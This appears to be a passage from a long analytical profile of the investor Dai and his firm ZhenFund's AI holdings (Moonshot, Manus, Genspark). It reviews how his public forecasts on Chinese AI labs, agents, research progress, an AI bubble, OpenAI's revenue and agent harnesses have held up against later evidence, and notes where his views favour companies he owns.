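China's restrictions affect how investors get their money out. Moonshot had to dismantle its overseas holding company before filing for its Hong Kong listing, after Chinese regulators took new steps, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. Jumei had raised its foreign money through the same kind of company.

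Moonshot's Beijing company took on new shareholders in July, including a fund linked to China's social security system, and its registered capital rose by about half, according to 鞭牛士's *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026). This was probably part of the same reorganisation. Moonshot will have more state-linked owners when it lists, which may help it with Chinese regulators but is unlikely to reassure American ones.

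A White House official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on Nvidia chips that the US doesn't allow China to buy. Moonshot has been discussing deals for Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host Kimi and share the revenue. If the US government acted on the accusation, those deals would be an obvious target.

### Cash and paper

Light Years Beyond is the only one of Dai's AI investments with a clear exit, and it probably returned little more than the original money. The gains on Moonshot, and any on Genspark, YouWare and vLLM, are unrealized unless ZhenFund has quietly sold some of its shares to later investors.

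Manus is harder to classify. Its first investors reportedly cashed out when Meta bought it, which would have given ZhenFund a large profit on Liu's investment. But ZhenFund later joined the talks to buy the company back, and by October it was a shareholder again. How much of the profit it kept depends on what it paid for its new stake, which is unclear.

A Moonshot listing would give Dai's biggest bet a public market price, though early shareholders usually have to wait some months to sell. After Jumei's earlier listing, Dai's shares lost most of their value while he still held nearly all of them.

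## What does Dai argue in Chinese tech media, and how have the forecasts held up?

Dai discusses the companies he has backed, and their competitors, for hours at a time on Chinese podcasts. On 9 March 2024, a year before Manus launched, he spoke about agents to just over fifty researchers and practitioners at an event in Beijing, according to ZhenFund's *ZhenCraft Review* (2024). He appeared on the talk series of the AI news outlet AI科技评论 that May. In early 2025 he gave an interview about what had become possible with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two models that work through a problem at length before they answer.

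In December 2025 Dai and Koji Yang named 2026 the "Year of R", for return, research and remember. They meant that AI would have to earn back the money spent on it, that researchers would need new methods, and that products would get better at remembering their users, according to the summary in 此话当真's *与 Koji 的 2026 开年对谈* (2025). Yang has founded three companies and runs 十字路口 (Crossing), a podcast about people putting AI to work, which had reached 119 episodes according to StationLM's *十字路口Crossing*.

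Dai explained the same ideas more fully on 31 December, in What's Next|科技早知道's *年终总结2* (2025). The host, who goes by 硅谷徐老师 ("Teacher Xu of Silicon Valley"), builds an AI web browser. Even Dai's name is wrong in the automatic transcript, so paraphrasing him is safer than quoting him.

A long interview from mid-2026 shows which of these views Dai later changed. Yopedia has an English summary of it, again with mangled names. The programme was probably 张小珺商业访谈录, because Dai uses its host, the financial journalist Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺), in one of his examples. Zhang's interviews run from two to seven hours, according to Pod Engine's *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*, and Dai had been a guest on the programme before.

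### How Chinese labs caught up

Dai told 科技早知道 that his biggest surprise of 2025 was how quickly Chinese developers had caught up. A year earlier he had been worried, even though he had invested in Moonshot. Chinese labs had fewer chips, less data and less money. Then o1 showed that a model could do better by using more computing power on each question, which seemed to give the richer labs another advantage. Yet by the end of 2025 Chinese models had replaced Meta's Llama as the leading models that anyone can download.

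Dai argues that American labs were still improving their models quickly, but in smaller steps than when ChatGPT first appeared, which gave others time to close the gap. He also argues that followers can skip many of the experiments that leaders had to run, because good methods don't stay secret for long and researchers at DeepSeek or Moonshot may well have been at university with people at the American labs.

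Followers can also train their models on a stronger model's answers, a shortcut known as distillation. Dai accepts that this helped Chinese labs a good deal, but says they also had their own ideas, often because they needed to save money. He mentions DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text, and Moonshot's work on Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training.

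These points explain how Chinese labs can get close to the front, but not how they can take the lead. At a January 2026 event with people from Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and Zhipu, Chinese AI leaders put the chance of taking the lead at no more than 20%, according to Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026). That doesn't contradict Dai, who said only that Chinese labs were close behind.

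Dai's optimism on this question has held up well against newer evidence. Global Times (2026) reported that in February 2026 developers ran more text through Chinese models than American ones for the first time on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Those figures leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and cheap models naturally do well on OpenRouter. Moonshot's K3 is better evidence, because it came close to the best American models in July.

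### Agents and the self-driving problem

Dai uses the self-driving car scale to explain what is hard about agents. At level 2, the system helps but a person has to keep watching, while at level 3 the person can look away. Dai puts real agents at level 3, so they also have to check their own work. A person still has to be responsible for mistakes an agent makes unsupervised.

Dai expects the automation of office work to follow much the same course as driverless cars. Ten years ago, the cars could already drive a dozen miles or so, but their makers needed another decade to deal with rare situations, help the cars recover from errors and become confident enough to accept liability for crashes. If an agent writes a report with mistakes in about 5% of it, the person who submits the report is responsible for it and must either check everything or risk submitting the mistakes. The amount to check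 also grows in proportion to how much the agent writes.

Models also make mistakes that no person would, such as misjudging whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, so it is hard to know where to look for errors. Dai therefore tends to believe the forecast by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who previously worked on self-driving at Tesla, that useful agents will take a decade.

Xu objected that human assistants make mistakes too, and that a badly booked flight doesn't kill anyone. Dai argues that wrong decisions can still cost a lot of money, and that users don't know a model's limits. Xu agreed with the second point and added that those limits keep shifting, whereas a manager roughly knows what a human assistant can do from one week to the next.

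Agents have since improved much faster than the comparison with cars suggests. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model can complete half of the time. In March 2025 it was about one hour. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026).

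That doesn't quite refute Dai. Succeeding half the time isn't good enough for someone who wants to stop watching, and tasks with checkable answers leave out the problem he worries about most. Driverless cars also still struggle with rare situations. In November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week, but California had just barred it from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, November 2026). Dai seems to have been right about the obstacle, but he underestimated how much people would pay for agents before anyone had removed it.

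### Did progress need a breakthrough?

In December 2025 Dai thought that existing training methods could still improve models a lot, but no longer exponentially. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then reward it for good answers (reinforcement learning). He argued that reaching AGI would require something new, because an AGI should be able to learn from a few examples and keep learning. The main candidates were continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it, and world models, which predict how surroundings change.

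Dai doubted that the largest labs were the best places to look. They compete on test scores, users and revenue, so a researcher with an unusual idea can be sidelined. He saw this as the reason for a wave of new research companies, such as Safe Superintelligence, led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

This forecast has held up worst. METR found in November 2026 that the length of task models can handle was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is the exponential growth Dai said had ended. Pretraining progress has sped up too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR used OpenAI's data to measure how well the company's models predicted OpenAI code they had not seen. Their prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

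Dai could still claim to be partly right. The standard scaling laws, formulas for how much a model should improve with more data and computing power, would have suggested a slowdown, so new research may well be behind the speed-up. But if so, that research happened at OpenAI, one of the big labs he thought were too busy competing, and in pretraining, the oldest part of the existing method.

Dai was still cautious in mid-2026. He argued that AI was very good at problems similar to those people had already solved, but that truly new creations, such as an original joke or a new mathematical theory, remained a human strength. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). A proof isn't a theory, and Alpöge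 guided the approach. But mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis since 1859, so it can't have been very similar to anything they had already solved.

### Idle chips and the bubble

Dai thinks AI share prices could collapse while every chip is still busy. People who doubt that AI is a bubble often contrast today's busy chips with the huge amounts of optical cable that telecom companies left unused after the dotcom crash. But share prices started to collapse in March 2000, while companies were still laying cable at full speed, and the waste became obvious only later. Investors trade on what they expect, so anyone who waits for idle chips before selling may already have lost half their money.

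He is right about the order, but this only removes a reason to feel safe and doesn't show that there is a bubble. His separate argument for a bubble was that 2026 would be the first year in which AI companies had to "hand in their homework" (交作业), in the form of users and revenue. He thought there was a real risk that they would fall short. He also thought expectations had already shrunk, because in 2023 many people talked about AGI by 2027, and two years later they were tracking ChatGPT's daily users and advertising plans.

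An AI bubble wouldn't trouble Dai much, because he thinks it would be a good one. He takes the distinction between good and bad bubbles from the book *Boom*. In a good bubble, professional investors who can afford the losses bet on a very different future, and they leave behind useful inventions and infrastructure even if they lose their money. In a bad one, ordinary people bet that things will stay as they are, as many buyers of Chinese flats did.

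Spending hasn't collapsed. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest up to $740 billion between them in 2026, based on company figures (Fortune, October 2026, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*), compared with about $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026...*). But Dai's question is more urgent now that Alphabet and Meta spend more cash than their businesses bring in (The Next Web, October 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*).

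By mid-2026 he was making the argument more clearly. A company buys tokens, the small units of text that AI developers charge for, and turns them into software, which then has to raise profits. He doubted the last step, because the equivalent of ten times as many engineers won't bring in ten times the revenue if nobody knows what to build. He said many companies that had used huge numbers of tokens in March had already cut back.

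Research published since then supports him. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). So the companies that sell AI have shown some results, but many of their customers haven't. Dai's forecast is hard to judge more precisely because he warned of a risk without saying what would count as failure.

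### The revenue Dai missed

OpenAI was the company he doubted most. In December he argued that only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid, that the billion people keenest to use it had mostly signed up already, and that Google was competing hard for the rest. He expected advertising mainly to take revenue from Google and Meta rather than create new revenue. He therefore thought OpenAI might end up like Yahoo, which had the first famous product of a new era but lost to Google because it never built strong enough defences.

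In the mid-2026 interview, Dai admitted he had got an important part of this wrong. Subscriptions had indeed slowed and advertising was arriving late, but OpenAI's revenue from businesses that use its models for coding had grown far more than he expected, because agents had become much better at programming. Yopedia describes his original forecast as a decline in OpenAI's revenue, which seems too strong, at least for the December podcast, where he expected growth to get harder but to continue.

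It's surprising that Dai missed this. He says he stayed optimistic about AI spending in late 2024 because he could see that coding and agents would use enormous numbers of tokens, but a year later he analysed OpenAI mainly as a consumer business.

Dai calls his approach "strong opinion, weakly held". After recognizing his mistake, he added memory makers, processors and other hardware in short supply to his investments. It is still unclear whether the comparison with Yahoo holds. By his account, Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue in March 2026, but by May OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was gaining more new users than Anthropic's Claude Code.

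### The harness

Claude Code and Codex are examples of what Dai calls a harness, the software that gives a model the tools, memory and context to work as an agent. He compares the model to a computer's processor and the harness to its operating system. Many harnesses can run on different companies' models, just as an operating system can run on Intel or AMD chips. A good harness also collects data on how people work, which its owner can use to improve the product.

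Dai argues that users rarely leave a harness once they have spent weeks setting it up. The rise of Codex casts some doubt on this. Codex offered abilities similar to Claude Code's for about half the price, and then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 narrowed the gap in quality. Codex's new users didn't necessarily switch from Claude Code, which may have kept most of its customers. But Codex's growth suggests that a cheaper rival with an improved model can still gain users quickly.

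Manus is better evidence for the value of the harness, since it grew quickly without a model of its own. But Dai credits the coding boom to two new versions of Claude, which could finish long tasks that earlier models could not. The harness probably matters most once a model is good enough, when it helps determine which company customers pay.

He also expects agents to start trading with each other. In his example, his own agent hires Zhang's to help prepare for an interview. About 1,000 yuan of the price covers tokens, and the other 9,000 pays for knowledge that only Zhang's agent has. Manus's Cue app, which gives agents wallets, is a step towards this, but ZhenFund owns part of Manus, so the app is hardly independent confirmation of his forecast.

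### Talking about his own companies

Several of Dai's arguments favor companies his firm has backed. Moonshot is worth more if Chinese labs can keep up with American ones, and Manus and Genspark are worth more if the harness matters as much as the model. He also tells founders to build general-purpose products instead of tools for a single industry, and gives Manus and Genspark as examples.

Dai was least convincing when he argued on 科技早知道 that Silicon Valley had somewhat overlooked general-purpose tools for demanding individual users, and that Chinese founders were especially good at making them. The argument is also one of his most convenient, since his evidence was a list of companies that ZhenFund had backed, including HeyGen and Opus Clip. But ChatGPT and Midjourney, an image generator, are successful American products that fit the same description.

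Dai is open about most of this. He named Kimi, Manus, Genspark and HeyGen as ZhenFund investments at the start of the episode, and mentioned the stake in Moonshot again when he discussed Chinese labs. On the stock market, he said he was a trader, not a professional in public shares, and had recently bought back in after selling most of his holdings. He also said he owned Tesla shares.

Some of Dai's interviewers have ties to him or his firm. ZhenFund lists Koji Yang as one of its venture partners, so the "Year of R" was a conversation between two people from the same firm. Xu introduced Dai as an old friend and had already interviewed founders from several of his companies.

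Dai's sceptical remarks deserve more weight when they could hurt his interests. As a part-owner of Manus, he gains nothing by telling listeners that agents can't yet take responsibility for their work. He also said he didn't know whether Manus was right to charge by use, which protects its profit margin but discourages people from using it. His praise for Manus did little harm, because the episode came out two days after Meta bought the company.

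Dai's warnings about a bubble hurt his own interests less than they appear to, because someone who has sold most of his shares can buy them back for less after a crash, and a firm that invests in young companies pays less for them in a bad year.

### Jobs, regulation and safety

Dai has said little about any of these. On jobs, Yopedia records in a single sentence that society will have to deal with unemployment by paying everyone a regular universal basic income or by redistributing tax. He expects new kinds of work to appear, as they did after the industrial revolution, but thinks the change is coming faster this time. He considers work hardest to replace when it is highly original or depends on trust. For example, an AI can help with an investment decision, but a person still has to bear the loss.

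Dai comes closest to discussing regulation when he talks about who is to blame for an agent's mistakes, though he doesn't propose a law. He wonders whether employees should one day be less responsible for work an AI did, and calls this a problem of organisation and culture as well as technology.

Dai's remarks on safety are about computer security. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, can read the files on its user's computer, which makes large companies nervous about offering anything similar. Dai sees this as an opportunity for start-ups, which can "move fast and break things". His comment is about competition and doesn't show what he thinks about the larger dangers of AI.
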